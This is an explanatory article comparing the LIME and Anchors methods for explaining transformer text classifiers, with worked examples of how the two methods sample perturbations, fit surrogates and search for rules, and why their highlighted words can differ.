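# Why LIME and Anchors Disagree When They Explain Transformer Text Classifiers

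## What do LIME and Anchors tell us about a text classifier's decision?

LIME and Anchors are methods for explaining a single decision of a machine-learning model. When a text classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories such as "positive" and "negative", or "real news" and "fake news") labels a text, they try to show which words led to that label. Both methods feed the classifier many altered copies of the text and record its outputs. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) then returns a number for each word. Anchors returns a short rule consisting of a few words that keep the label the same almost regardless of how the rest of the text changes.

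Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin proposed LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) and Anchors two years later. The two methods can pick out different words when run on the same text and the same classifier. Whether this disagreement is a problem depends on what the classifier does and what each method's output means.

### What the classifier computes

The classifiers discussed here belong to the BERT family. Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google introduced the original model in *BERT* (2018), and descendants such as RoBERTa and DistilBERT keep most of its design. Chatbots now run on far larger models, but researchers still often use BERT-style classifiers, partly because they take little compute to train.

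Training has two stages. In the first, the model trains on ordinary English text (books and Wikipedia, about 3.3 billion words for the original BERT). A random 15% of the pieces are selected, most of those are blanked, and the model learns to predict the originals from the text on either side. In the second stage, called fine-tuning, the model trains on labeled examples, such as film reviews marked positive or negative, and all its parameters are adjusted so that it predicts the labels correctly.

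The trained classifier handles a new text in three steps. First, it splits the text into tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words. BERT has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. Common words get their own token, and rarer words are split into pieces called subwords. *Summary of the tokenizers*, a guide from the software company Hugging Face, gives the example of "gpu", which BERT's tokenizer splits into "gp" and "##u". The double hash shows that the "u" attaches to the piece before it. The splits depend on the vocabulary, so "annoyingly" might become two pieces or three, according to Hugging Face's *Tokenization algorithms*.

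Next, in the smaller of the two original BERT models, each token becomes a list of 768 numbers. Twelve successive layers revise each token's list using all the other tokens, to the left and to the right, so the numbers for a word depend on its context. The numbers for "bad" in "not bad" differ from those for "bad" in "bad acting", and deleting "not" changes the numbers for "bad" too.

The last step turns all this into a label. BERT puts a special marker in front of every text, and the marker's final list of numbers, $C$, serves as a digest of the whole. Fine-tuning adds a table of weights, $W$, with one row per label, and the classifier computes

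$$p = \operatorname{softmax}(CW^{\top})$$

The product $CW^{\top}$ contains one score per label. The softmax function raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the results are positive and sum to 1. If a review scores 2.0 for "positive" and −0.6 for "negative", the probabilities are about 0.93 and 0.07. The classifier predicts the label with the highest probability.

The model does not produce a list of reasons at any point in this process. Even the smaller BERT has 110 million parameters, and listing them would not help explain why it classified a particular review as positive.

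### Explaining one decision from the outside

One response is to use a local explanation, which accounts for the model's decision on one input and not for the rest of its behaviour. The hope is that a model too complicated to describe as a whole behaves fairly simply on texts close to that input. Ribeiro and colleagues want an explanation to match the model on those nearby texts, but they point out that this doesn't guarantee a match elsewhere. A word that matters a lot in one review may hardly matter across reviews in general, and vice versa.

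Both methods explore the neighbourhood of the original text by running the classifier on perturbations, which are copies of the text with some words deleted or replaced. Each method uses the results to build a surrogate, a simple model or rule that imitates the classifier near the original text. LIME's surrogate is a weighted sum over words, while Anchors uses an if-then rule.

LIME and Anchors both describe a text by which whole words are present or absent, while the classifier works with tokens and long lists of numbers. This is deliberate, because nobody can read an explanation written in BERT's internal numbers.

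The literature describes LIME and Anchors as "model-agnostic" because they need only a classifier's inputs and outputs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) lists several other ways to score words, including methods that use gradients (how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in a token's numbers) and methods that use the model's attention weights, both of which require access to the model's internals. Because LIME and Anchors don't need this access, the same tool can explain a BERT classifier, an older statistical model and a commercial service that returns only its answers, and someone choosing between these classifiers can compare the explanations.

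If two classifiers give identical outputs on every perturbation, LIME and Anchors will each explain both classifiers in the same way, apart from random variation, however differently the classifiers work inside. Whether this is a defect depends on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) identify this assumption behind much of the research on evaluating explanations, but they don't endorse it. The safe reading is that a LIME or Anchors explanation describes how the classifier's output responds to changes in the words, and any further claim about the classifier's inner workings needs separate evidence.

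### Accurate and convincing are different things

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model does, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. The two are easy to confuse because a convincing explanation feels accurate.

In the LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier, of an older and simpler kind than BERT, to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It got 94% of the test posts right. When they explained one of its decisions, LIME put weight on "Posting", "Host" and "Re". These words have nothing to do with religion, but the explanation fits the training data, where "Posting" appeared in 22% of the examples and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier apparently relied on this correlation. An explanation that highlighted "God" and "scripture" instead would have satisfied most readers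 and hidden the problem.

Jacovi and Goldberg think that confusing a persuasive explanation with a faithful one is dangerous. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. If the explanation is persuasive but wrong, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation at all. They also argue that human ratings can't settle whether an explanation is faithful, since people who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation. Researchers therefore have to test faithfulness indirectly, for example by removing the highlighted words and checking whether the prediction changes. Sun gives a similar account of the position in 2026, saying that researchers rely on indirect tests because nobody can observe the model's decision process directly, and that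 different tests may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

### The two outputs side by side

In this invented example, a classifier labels the review "Slow start, but the cast is not bad and the ending is wonderful" as positive, with a probability of 0.93. LIME and Anchors might explain the prediction as follows.

| | LIME | Anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Output | wonderful +0.32, not +0.23, slow −0.15, bad +0.02, all other words near 0 | IF the text contains "not" and "bad", THEN the prediction is positive |
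| What comes with it | A sign and a size for every word | Precision 0.98, coverage 0.25 |

A LIME weight is the coefficient for a word's presence in LIME's surrogate model. The +0.32 for "wonderful" means, roughly, that keeping the word in the text rather than removing it raises the probability of "positive" by 0.32 on average. A negative weight, such as the one for "slow", counts as evidence against the label.

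The Anchors method returns a rule called an anchor, a set of words from the text that preserves the predicted label in nearly all perturbations that keep them. Its precision is the share of those perturbations that receive the original label, so 0.98 means that 98 in 100 altered copies containing both "not" and "bad" were still classified as positive. Coverage measures how widely the rule applies, here as the share of all perturbations that contain the anchor. If each word independently has a 50% chance of being kept, a two-word anchor has a coverage of 0.25. The rule doesn't apply to a text that lacks either word. Anchors also considers only the label, so a copy whose probability drops from 0.93 to 0.55 counts as unchanged, whereas LIME treats that drop as a large effect.

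In the table, LIME gives "bad" almost no weight, while Anchors makes it half of the rule. This can happen if the classifier treats "bad" as strongly negative on its own and as mild praise after "not". Keeping "bad" then raises the probability of a positive label in perturbations that still contain "not" and lowers it in those that don't, so the two effects nearly cancel and LIME's weight is close to zero. Anchors includes "bad" because "not" and "bad" together are enough for a positive label. "Wonderful" on its own is not enough, because some perturbations keep "wonderful" and "bad" but lose "not", and the classifier labels those negative. Both outputs are accurate about this classifier, though someone who looked only at the highlighted words would think they contradict each other.

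### Why the same researchers built a second method

LIME's weights hold for texts similar to the one being explained, but its output doesn't show how similar a text must be. In November 2016, nine months after the LIME preprint, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin raised this problem with their own method, which they now called "linear LIME", in *Nothing Else Matters* (2016). In one example, a model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The linear explanation gave some insight into one person's prediction, but a reader couldn't tell whether the same weights applied to the next person. Their alternative, aLIME (the "a" stands for anchor), gave the rule that if a person's education stopped at high school or earlier, the model would almost always predict the lower income, whatever the person's other attributes.

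*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) opens with a sentiment classifier and two short sentences, one containing "not bad" and the other "not good". LIME gave "not" a positive weight in the first sentence. A reader who applied that weight to the second would wrongly expect "not" to push the prediction towards positive. Anchors returned "not bad" as a rule for positive and "not good" as a rule for negative, and each rule includes the conditions under which it applies. By default, an anchor must have a precision of at least 0.95, and the method favors wider coverage among the rules that meet this threshold.

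Anchors therefore addressed a complaint about the scope of explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues wanted people to know when an explanation also applies to another text, and that aim doesn't require an anchor to contain the words with the largest LIME weights.

### Why people expect the same words, and how to measure the overlap

In *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data*, Lopardo and Garreau (2022) found that LIME and Anchors can select different words from a document even for very simple classifiers, where the important words are known in advance. They note that a user who sees the two subsets of words expects them to roughly match. This expectation is natural because the same researchers developed both methods, both methods alter the text and observe the classifier's output, and both display their explanations as text with some words highlighted.

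To say how different two sets of words are, researchers often use Jaccard similarity, the number of words the sets share divided by the number of words in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The similarity runs from 0 (no words in common) to 1 (identical sets). In the invented review, LIME's three largest weights, ignoring signs, belong to "wonderful", "not" and "slow", and the anchor is "not" and "bad". The two sets contain four different words and share one, "not", so the similarity is 1/4, or 0.25.

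The measure ignores the sign and size of LIME's weights, so a word with a weight of 0.32 counts the same as one with 0.02. It also depends on where someone cuts off LIME's list, because LIME ranks all the words while an anchor has a definite length. In the example, the similarity is 1/3 with LIME's top two words, 1/4 with the top three and 1/2 with the top four, although neither explanation has changed. A two-word anchor can't score above 0.4 against a list of five, even when both of its words are on the list. Lopardo and Garreau avoid this mismatch by cutting LIME's list to the length of the anchor for each document. They then compare each method's words with the words that matter most in a classifier whose weights they know.

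## How does LIME put weights on words?

LIME's weights are coefficients from a linear regression. LIME makes several thousand perturbed copies of the text by removing words, then fits the regression to predict the classifier's probability for each copy from the words that remain. The meaning of a weight therefore depends on how LIME makes the copies and how much each one counts in the regression.

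### From one review to 5,000 texts

LIME splits the text at every character that isn't a letter, a digit or an underscore, according to the copy of its source code on the website uithub. "Isn't" therefore becomes "isn" and "t", which LIME can delete separately. LIME then lists the distinct words. The invented review from earlier, "Slow start, but the cast is not bad and the ending is wonderful", has thirteen words but eleven distinct ones, because "the" and "is" both occur twice.

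Next, LIME draws a number from 1 to 11, each equally likely, picks that many distinct words at random, and deletes every occurrence of each. If it draws 4 and picks "start", "the", "not" and "and", the perturbation reads "Slow , but cast is bad ending is wonderful". Spaces and punctuation stay in place. LIME records which of the eleven words remain as a row of ones and zeros, runs the classifier on the perturbed text, and stores the probability of "positive". The LIME package's documentation gives a default of 5,000 texts, which in the code means 4,999 perturbations plus the original.

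Because every number of deletions is equally likely, about 450 of these perturbations lose a single word and about 450 lose all eleven. Any given word survives in slightly under half of them. The words don't survive independently, though: a perturbation with few deletions keeps almost everything, and one with many deletions keeps almost nothing. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, calculated that $p$ particular words out of $d$ all survive with probability

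$$\frac{d-p}{(p+1)\,d}$$

In a long text, this means that two given words are both kept about a third of the time. If an independent coin flip decided whether to keep each word, it would be a quarter of the time.

Deleting every occurrence of a word at once makes sense for a classifier that only counts words. BERT also uses word order. For classifiers like this, LIME has an option that treats each occurrence as a separate word. With that option, LIME replaces each removed word with a meaningless filler word instead of closing the gap, so the classifier receives unnatural text with or without the option.

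### What counts as close

LIME gives each perturbation a proximity weight, which determines how much it counts in the regression. (This is separate from a LIME weight, which belongs to a word.) The proximity weight depends on the cosine distance between the perturbation's row of ones and zeros and the original's row, which is all ones. If a share $s$ of the distinct words is missing, the distance is

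$$D = 1-\sqrt{1-s}$$

and the proximity weight is

$$\pi = \exp\left(-\frac{D^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

The bandwidth $\nu$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance, and its default is 0.25. The last column below shows a narrower bandwidth for comparison.

| Distinct words removed | Distance | Proximity weight, $\nu = 0.25$ | Proximity weight, $\nu = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
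| 25% | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| 50% | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.14 | below 0.001 |
| 90% | 0.68 | 0.02 | below 0.001 |

The package's code writes the formula differently but gives the same weights. It multiplies the distance by 100 to get $D$, then computes $\sqrt{\exp(-D^2/25^2)}$, where 25 is the default width. With half the words removed, $D$ is 29.3, the exponential is about 0.25, and its square root is 0.50. The formula in the original LIME paper has no square root, so it gives 0.25 with the same width.

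LIME defines "local" broadly, giving a perturbation with half its words missing half the weight of the original. In a long text, perturbations that have lost more than a quarter of their distinct words carry about 52% of the total proximity weight, while those that have lost at most a tenth carry about 20%. The explanation therefore depends heavily on how the classifier behaves on fragments of the text.

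Mardaoui and Garreau point out that the proximity weight depends only on how many words are deleted, not on which ones. Deleting "not" from the review turns mild praise of the cast into criticism, while deleting "and" changes almost nothing, yet both perturbations get a proximity weight of 0.98. A perturbation therefore counts as "local" if it keeps most of the same words, even if its meaning is different.

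A narrower bandwidth would keep the regression closer to the original, but it would also leave fewer perturbations with any real influence. Changing the bandwidth can even reverse the sign of a word's weight. In one explanation, Mardaoui and Garreau found that the LIME weight of the word "came" was negative at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth and find the default unsatisfactory in many respects. The documentation of ELI5, a Python library with its own version of LIME, also warns that neighbourhoods of different sizes can give opposite explanations. But when Mardaoui and Garreau explained a small decision tree at bandwidths of 0.05 and 0.35, the words kept their order and the weights changed only slightly.

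### Fitting the linear model

Ribeiro and colleagues define an explanation as the solution to an optimisation problem:

$$\hat g=\arg\min_{g\in G}\,\bigl[L(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)\bigr]$$

Here $x$ is the original text, and $f$ is the classifier's probability for the label in question. $G$ is a family of models simple enough for a person to read, and $g$ is one of them. $\pi_x$ gives the proximity weights. The loss $L$ measures how poorly $g$ approximates $f$ near $x$, and $\Omega(g)$ measures how complicated $g$ is. The explanation $\hat g$ is the surrogate with the lowest total of $L$ and $\Omega(g)$.

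The formula would allow $G$ to contain decision trees or lists of rules. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues use linear models and a weighted squared error,

$$L(f,g,\pi_x)=\sum_{z,z'}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2$$

where $z$ is a perturbation and $z'$ is its row of ones and zeros. Their $\Omega$ is a hard limit: it is zero if the surrogate uses at most $K$ words and infinite if it uses more.

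Finding the best $K$ words exactly would take too long, so LIME approximates. The original paper selects words with the lasso, a kind of regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and then computes their weights by least squares. The current package instead fits a model to all the words, keeps those with the largest coefficients in absolute value (ten by default), and fits a new model to those words alone. If the user requests six words or fewer, it builds the list one word at a time, always adding the word that most improves the fit.

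The final fit is a ridge regression, which adds a small penalty on large coefficients:

$$\min_{\beta}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i\Bigl(y_i-\beta_0-\sum_j\beta_j z_{ij}\Bigr)^2+\lambda\sum_j\beta_j^2$$

Here, $y_i$ is the classifier's probability for perturbation $i$, $z_{ij}$ is 1 if the perturbation contains word $j$, $\beta_0$ is a constant and $\beta_j$ is the LIME weight of word $j$. The package sets $\lambda$ to 1. Mardaoui and Garreau argue that the penalty is small enough to ignore with 5,000 perturbations and a few dozen words.

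Refitting the model on only the displayed words affects the weights more. Words tend to stay in the perturbed texts together, so the displayed words pick up part of the effect of the words that LIME left out. Someone who asks for five words instead of ten can get different weights for the same words, even if the perturbations are identical.

### The weights LIME converges to

With too few perturbations, the weights vary from run to run, but they settle on fixed values as the number grows. Mardaoui and Garreau derived an exact formula for those values, assuming that LIME skips the word-selection step. Their convergence guarantee is very loose, because the number of perturbations it requires grows with $e^{10/\nu^2}$, which is $e^{160}$ at the default bandwidth $\nu$. They suspect that at least its dependence on text length is too pessimistic. In their experiments on Yelp reviews, 5,000 perturbations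 brought the weights close to the predicted values.

The formula becomes readable for a long text and a very wide bandwidth, where all perturbations count equally:

$$\beta_j\approx 3\left(\mathbb{E}[f\mid w_j\text{ kept}]-\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k}\mathbb{E}[f\mid w_k\text{ kept}]\right)$$

The first term is the classifier's average output when word $w_j$ is kept. The second is the typical value of that average across words. To see why the comparison is needed, suppose a classifier outputs 1 if "wonderful" is present and 0 otherwise. Its average output is 2/3 on perturbations that keep "cast" and 1/3 on those that remove it, because "cast" and "wonderful" tend to be kept together. Subtracting one average from the other would give "cast" an effect of 1/3. The regression corrects for this and gives "wonderful" a weight of 1 and every other word a weight of about 0.

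Mardaoui and Garreau then worked through classifiers simple enough that the right answer is fairly clear. One kind outputs 1 only if $p$ particular words are all present. For a long text and a wide bandwidth, their result for each of those words simplifies to

$$\beta_j\approx\frac{6}{(p+1)(p+2)}$$

LIME gives each word in a rule a weight of 1 if the rule has one word, 0.5 if it has two and 0.3 if it has three. Words outside the rule get weights near 0, so LIME finds the right words. In rules of two or more words, however, the weight understates the effect of deleting a word from the original text. Deleting either word in a two-word rule lowers the output from 1 to 0, twice the drop the weight suggests. The weight is smaller because many perturbations already lack the other word, so removing this one makes no difference. At the default bandwidth, which favours texts with fewer words removed,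 the weight in a two-word rule rises to about 0.63.

The weights for more complicated rules follow from linearity, which means that the weights for the sum of two models are the sums of their weights. Mardaoui and Garreau used a small decision tree that outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". The same calculation gives a weight of 0.7 to "food" and 0.2 each to "about" and "everything". In a review with all three words, deleting only "food" doesn't change the output, since the other two still trigger the rule. LIME gives "food" the largest weight anyway, because its presence determines the output in many of the copies with words deleted.

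They also analysed linear classifiers built on TF-IDF, an older way of turning a text into numbers that scores each word higher if it is frequent in the text and rare elsewhere. If $\lambda_j$ is the classifier's own coefficient for a word and $\phi_j$ is the word's TF-IDF score in the original, then

$$\beta_j\approx 1.36\,\lambda_j\phi_j$$

This is a good result for LIME, because the weights are proportional to what each word contributes to the output. The factor of 1.36 arises because TF-IDF rescales every text's vector to the same length, so deleting some words gives the remaining words higher scores than they had in the original text. The derivation assumes a very wide bandwidth and no dominant word, but its predictions also matched experiments at the default settings.

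These results show that LIME finds the words that matter when the model is simple. They don't show this for BERT, which is neither a short rule nor a weighted sum of word scores. The results for simple models also have a small gap. Mardaoui and Garreau could not prove that LIME gives a weight of exactly zero to any word the model ignores, although an earlier analysis proved the equivalent for tabular data.

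### Reading a weight

A LIME weight is a word's average effect on the label's probability. The regression estimates that effect with the other words held fixed, and perturbations with larger proximity weights count for more. With two labels, a word's weight for one label is the negative of its weight for the other, because the two probabilities sum to 1.

The blog post in the package's code subtracts the weights of removed words from the predicted probability. In its example, a random forest (a classifier that averages many decision trees) gives a newsgroup post a 0.57 probability of being about atheism. The words "Host" and "NNTP" have weights of 0.14 and 0.12 towards atheism, so removing both should leave 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31. The blog post reports that the actual probability is close to that. Subtraction works there because the classifier is almost linear around that text, but it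 can fail badly, as the decision tree above shows.

It's worth checking LIME's weights by deleting the highlighted words and running the classifier again, which takes little compute. ELI5's *black box text classifiers* does this for a text whose highlighted words include "kidney", "stones" and "medication". After the deletion, the classifier gave the text a probability of 0.376 of belonging to a medical newsgroup and 0.414 of belonging to one about Christianity. The tutorial calls this a large change and uses it to confirm that the highlighted words matter. It also stresses that the weights describe the surrogate, not the classifier.

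LIME can measure a word's effect on the classifier's probabilities or on its raw scores from before the softmax. Interpreto, a library for explaining transformer models, uses raw scores by default and makes only 100 perturbations. The same effect can look quite different on the two scales. Suppose a word adds 1 to the gap between the scores for "positive" and "negative". If the gap was 0, the probability of "positive" rises from 0.50 to 0.73, but if the gap was already 2.6, it rises only from 0.93 to 0.97. So even if a classifier's scores are a plain sum over words, its probabilities are not linear, and when LIME uses probabilities, a word can get a small weight because the other words have already made the classifier confident.

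### What a sum over words cannot express

A linear surrogate gives each word a fixed effect, whatever the other words are, so it can't fully capture a phrase like "not bad". For example, a classifier might give a neutral text a 0.50 probability of being positive. "Bad" alone lowers that probability to 0.25, "not bad" raises it to 0.75, and "not" alone leaves it unchanged. For a long text and a wide bandwidth, the best linear fit compares with the classifier as follows.

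| Words kept | Classifier | Linear surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| "not" only | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| "bad" only | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| both | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The surrogate gives "not" a weight of +0.25 and "bad" a weight of 0. As in the invented review, the effects of "bad" with and without "not" cancel out (here +0.25 and −0.25). The surrogate attributes to "not" alone an effect that it has only in front of "bad". At the default bandwidth, the weights are about +0.32 for "not" and +0.07 for "bad", because "not" is present more often in the perturbations that LIME weights most heavily. A reader could not work out the rule from either pair of weights.

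Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that if a classifier is highly non-linear even close to the text, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggested measuring how well the surrogate fits the perturbations and showing the user the result. The package returns $R^2$, the share of the variation in the classifier's output that the surrogate reproduces. In the "not bad" example it is 0.53, which should make a reader doubt the explanation. But $R^2$ doesn't show which words interact, and it can be high even when the surrogate misses an interaction that affects only a few perturbations.

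The limitation comes from using single words as the variables, so a different surrogate can reduce it. ELI5 includes pairs of neighbouring words by default, so "not bad" can have its own weight. Its documentation also describes an option for classifiers that treat a word differently at the beginning and the end of a text, but this option makes explanations noisier and may need more perturbations.

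## How does Anchors find its rule?

Anchors builds its rule one word at a time. It starts with an empty rule, measures how often the classifier keeps its label when the text changes, and adds the word that most increases that rate. It stops once the classifier keeps its label under nearly every change to the remaining words. Because Anchors tests words together, its rule can include "not" and "bad" as a pair, which a sum over single words can't express.

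### What a rule has to satisfy

Ribeiro and colleagues define the precision of a rule $A$ as

$$\operatorname{prec}(A)=\mathbb{E}_{D(z\mid A)}\bigl[\mathbf{1}_{f(x)=f(z)}\bigr]$$

Here $x$ is the original text and $f(x)$ is the label the classifier gives it. $D(z\mid A)$ is the distribution of perturbations that keep every word in $A$. The term in brackets is 1 if a perturbation $z$ gets the original label and 0 if it doesn't. A rule must have a precision of at least $\tau$ (0.95 by default) to count as an anchor.

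A long text has far too many perturbations to run them all, so Anchors estimates precision from a sample. A lucky sample could make a poor rule look good, and Ribeiro and colleagues therefore ask for

$$P\bigl(\operatorname{prec}(A)\ge\tau\bigr)\ge 1-\delta$$

The rule's true precision is fixed, so the probability refers to the randomness of the sampling. Roughly, $\delta$ is the risk the user accepts that a rule passes the test even though its true precision is below $\tau$.

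Many rules may pass, and Ribeiro and colleagues prefer the one with the widest coverage, written $\operatorname{cov}(A)$. The full problem is

$$\max_{A}\ \operatorname{cov}(A)\quad\text{subject to}\quad P\bigl(\operatorname{prec}(A)\ge\tau\bigr)\ge 1-\delta$$

### A coin flip for every other word

Precision and coverage depend on how Anchors perturbs the text. The official software starts with $n$ identical copies of the text. For each word outside the rule, it draws a number between 0 and $n$ from a binomial distribution, picks that many copies at random, and replaces the word in those copies (by default with the placeholder "UNK").

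Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *A Sea of Words*, proved that this procedure is equivalent to a simpler one, in which each word outside the rule is replaced independently with probability 1/2 in every copy. If the software replaces a word in $\ell$ of the $n$ copies, any one copy loses the word with probability $\ell/n$. Since $\ell$ is $n/2$ on average, the overall probability is 1/2. A similar calculation shows that two given copies both lose the word with probability 1/4, as they would with separate coin flips.

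LIME's perturbations range from almost intact to almost empty, but Anchors' coin flips nearly always remove about half of the words outside the rule. In a 100-word text with a two-word rule, Anchors removes an average of 49 of the other 98 words, and more than 95% of its perturbations lose between 39 and 59. Perturbations that lose ten words or fewer make up about a tenth of LIME's sample and practically never occur in Anchors'. Anchors also counts all its perturbations equally, whereas LIME weights them by their proximity to the original text.

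A precision of 0.98 therefore means that the label usually stays the same when about half the other words are removed. It doesn't directly measure what happens when someone edits one or two of them.

### Why the shortest rule wins

If each word survives a coin flip, a perturbation contains a particular set of words with probability

$$\operatorname{cov}(A)=\left(\tfrac12\right)^{|A|}$$

where $|A|$ is the number of words in the rule. A four-word rule has a coverage of about 0.06, whichever words it contains. Lopardo and Garreau point out that maximising coverage is then the same as minimising length. The problem becomes

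$$\min_A\ |A|\quad\text{subject to}\quad\operatorname{prec}(A)\ge 0.95$$

Ribeiro and colleagues also looked for the shortest rule with high precision in the original formulation, their 2016 paper on aLIME. They reasoned that short rules apply to more inputs and take less effort to read.

Coverage can also mean the share of real documents that contain the anchor, which is how Lopardo and colleagues define it. In their example, the anchor for a restaurant review is "great", "not", "bad" and "fine", and its coverage is 0.12 because 12% of the reviews in the dataset contain all four words. This version does depend on which words are in the anchor, because a rule made of common words applies more often than an equally long rule made of rare ones. But it can be slow to compute, and a user may not have a suitable collection of documents, so the default software minimises length here too.

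The two kinds of coverage are easy to mix up. A two-word rule gets a coverage of 0.25 from coin flips, regardless of what share of real reviews it applies to.

### Adding words one at a time

A text with $n$ words has $2^n$ possible rules, counting the empty one. The invented 13-word review ("Slow start, but the cast is not bad and the ending is wonderful") has 8,192, and a 133-word review has about $10^{40}$. Most texts have too many rules to test them all. If Anchors adds one word per round and keeps only the best rule each time, it reaches a four-word rule in the longer review after comparing 526 candidates.

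A simplified classifier shows how the search works on the invented review. If a text contains "bad", the classifier labels it positive only if it also contains "not". If "bad" is absent, the label is positive only if the text contains "wonderful". With coin-flip perturbations, the precision of each rule can be calculated exactly.

| Words in the rule | Precision |
|---|---|
| none | 0.50 |
| "bad" | 0.50 |
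| "cast" (or any other irrelevant word) | 0.50 |
| "not" | 0.75 |
| "wonderful" | 0.75 |
| "wonderful", "bad" | 0.50 |
| "not", "bad" | 1.00 |
| "not", "wonderful" | 1.00 |

In the first round, "bad" looks as useless as "cast", because keeping it helps only if "not" is kept too. "Not" and "wonderful" tie for first place. If the search picks "not", it can find either two-word anchor in the second round. If it picks "wonderful", it can only find "not" and "wonderful", and the reader never sees the phrase "not bad".

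The anchor "not" and "wonderful" would match LIME's top two words exactly, giving a Jaccard similarity of 1 instead of the 1/3 for "not" and "bad". Both rules are valid for this classifier, so the apparent disagreement with LIME would depend on how the search broke a tie.

### Deciding where to spend the samples

In practice, Anchors has to estimate these precisions, and each perturbation requires running the classifier once. Testing every candidate equally often would waste most of the runs on words like "cast".

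Ribeiro and colleagues treat this as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who faces several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown odds. Each candidate rule is a machine. Pulling its arm means perturbing the text once while keeping the rule's words, and the reward is 1 if the label stays the same and 0 if it changes. The goal is to find the best machine in as few pulls as possible, regardless of the rewards collected along the way.

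Their method for this is KL-LUCB, from Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan (2013), in *Information Complexity in Bandit Subset Selection*. It keeps a lower and an upper bound on the precision of every candidate, and repeats the following steps:

1. Find the candidate with the highest estimated precision so far.
2. Among the others, find the one with the highest upper bound, which is the most serious rival.
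3. Draw another perturbation for each of these two and update their bounds.
4. Stop when the rival's upper bound exceeds the leader's lower bound by no more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$.

A candidate that does badly early on soon has a low upper bound and gets few further samples. The tolerance lets the search stop when the best candidates are equally precise or nearly so. "Not" and "wonderful" both have a true precision of 0.75, so no amount of sampling could separate them, and without a tolerance the search could go on forever. With a tolerance of 0.15 and the simplified bounds described below, it would stop after roughly 150 perturbations of each.

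Because of the tolerance, KL-LUCB may not choose the best candidate. In each round, it guarantees with probability at least $1-\delta$ that the chosen candidate's precision is within $\varepsilon$ of the best one's. It doesn't guarantee that the finished rule is the shortest possible, since a good choice in one round can lead to a worse rule later.

### When is a rule certain enough?

After each round, Anchors checks whether the winning rule qualifies as an anchor. The rule passes if the lower bound on its precision is above 0.95 and fails if the upper bound is below 0.95. If 0.95 lies between the two, Anchors draws more perturbations until one of the bounds crosses it.

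The bounds come from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which here measures how surprising an observed share $p$ would be if the true precision were $q$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p,q)=p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

In a simplified version with $\delta=0.1$, the lower bound after $n$ perturbations is the value of $q$ below $p$ that satisfies

$$n\cdot\mathrm{KL}(p,q)=\ln\frac{1}{0.1}\approx 2.30$$

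Suppose 97 of 100 perturbations keep the label. Then $p=0.97$, and $\mathrm{KL}(0.97,q)$ has to equal 0.023, which gives a lower bound $q$ of about 0.92. The observed share is above 0.95, but a rule with a true precision of 0.93 could have produced it by chance, so this rule hasn't passed yet. If 970 of 1,000 perturbations keep the label, the divergence only has to equal 0.0023, so the lower bound rises to about 0.957 and the rule passes.

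The number of perturbations needed depends heavily on how far the observed share is above the threshold.

| Share of perturbations that keep the label | Perturbations needed to pass |
|---|---|
| 100% | 45 |
| 99% | about 95 |
| 98% | about 190 |
| 97% | about 470 |
| 96% | about 2,040 |

Hoeffding's inequality, an older kind of bound that aLIME used to compare candidates, would require many more perturbations because it doesn't account for shares close to 1 varying less from sample to sample. For 97 out of 100, it gives a lower bound of only 0.86, and a rule with an observed share of 97% would need about 2,880 perturbations to pass.

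Full bandit methods can be stricter than this simplified version. When a search keeps checking until a rule passes, each check is another chance for a bad rule to pass by luck, and an allowance larger than 2.30 can compensate for that. Kaufmann's *The information complexity of best-arm identification* gives an upper bound of the same form for KL-UCB, a related algorithm. The allowance in that bound is the logarithm of the number of rounds so far.

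Software can also be more lenient. The search code in Alibi, an open-source library of explanation methods, has a stopping tolerance of 0.05, according to Seldon's reference page, *alibi.explainers.anchors.anchor_base module*. If the code subtracts this tolerance from the threshold, a lower bound above 0.90 is enough, and 97 out of 100 would pass straight away.

### Keeping more than one candidate

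A search that keeps only one rule can't undo a bad choice. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore use beam search, which keeps the best $B$ rules from each round and tries adding a word to each in the next. With $B=2$, the search on the invented review would keep both "not" and "wonderful" after the first round, so it could still reach "not bad".

Beam search can also continue past the first rule that passes. It keeps the passing rule with the widest coverage and drops any candidate whose coverage is no wider. This is safe because adding words to a rule can never increase its coverage. The search ends when no candidates remain.

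The 2018 paper used beam search for all its examples and experiments, but Alibi's default text settings disable most of it, according to Seldon's *alibi.explainers.anchors.anchor_text module*.

| Setting | 2018 paper | Alibi default for text |
|---|---|---|
| Precision threshold $\tau$ | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Accepted risk $\delta$ | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Tolerance between candidates | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Rules kept per round, $B$ | 10 | 1 |
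| Stops at the first rule that passes | no | yes |

With $B=1$, the search is the greedy version that Ribeiro and colleagues describe first and then improve on. With its default settings, Alibi runs a faster and less thorough search than the one used for the paper's results.

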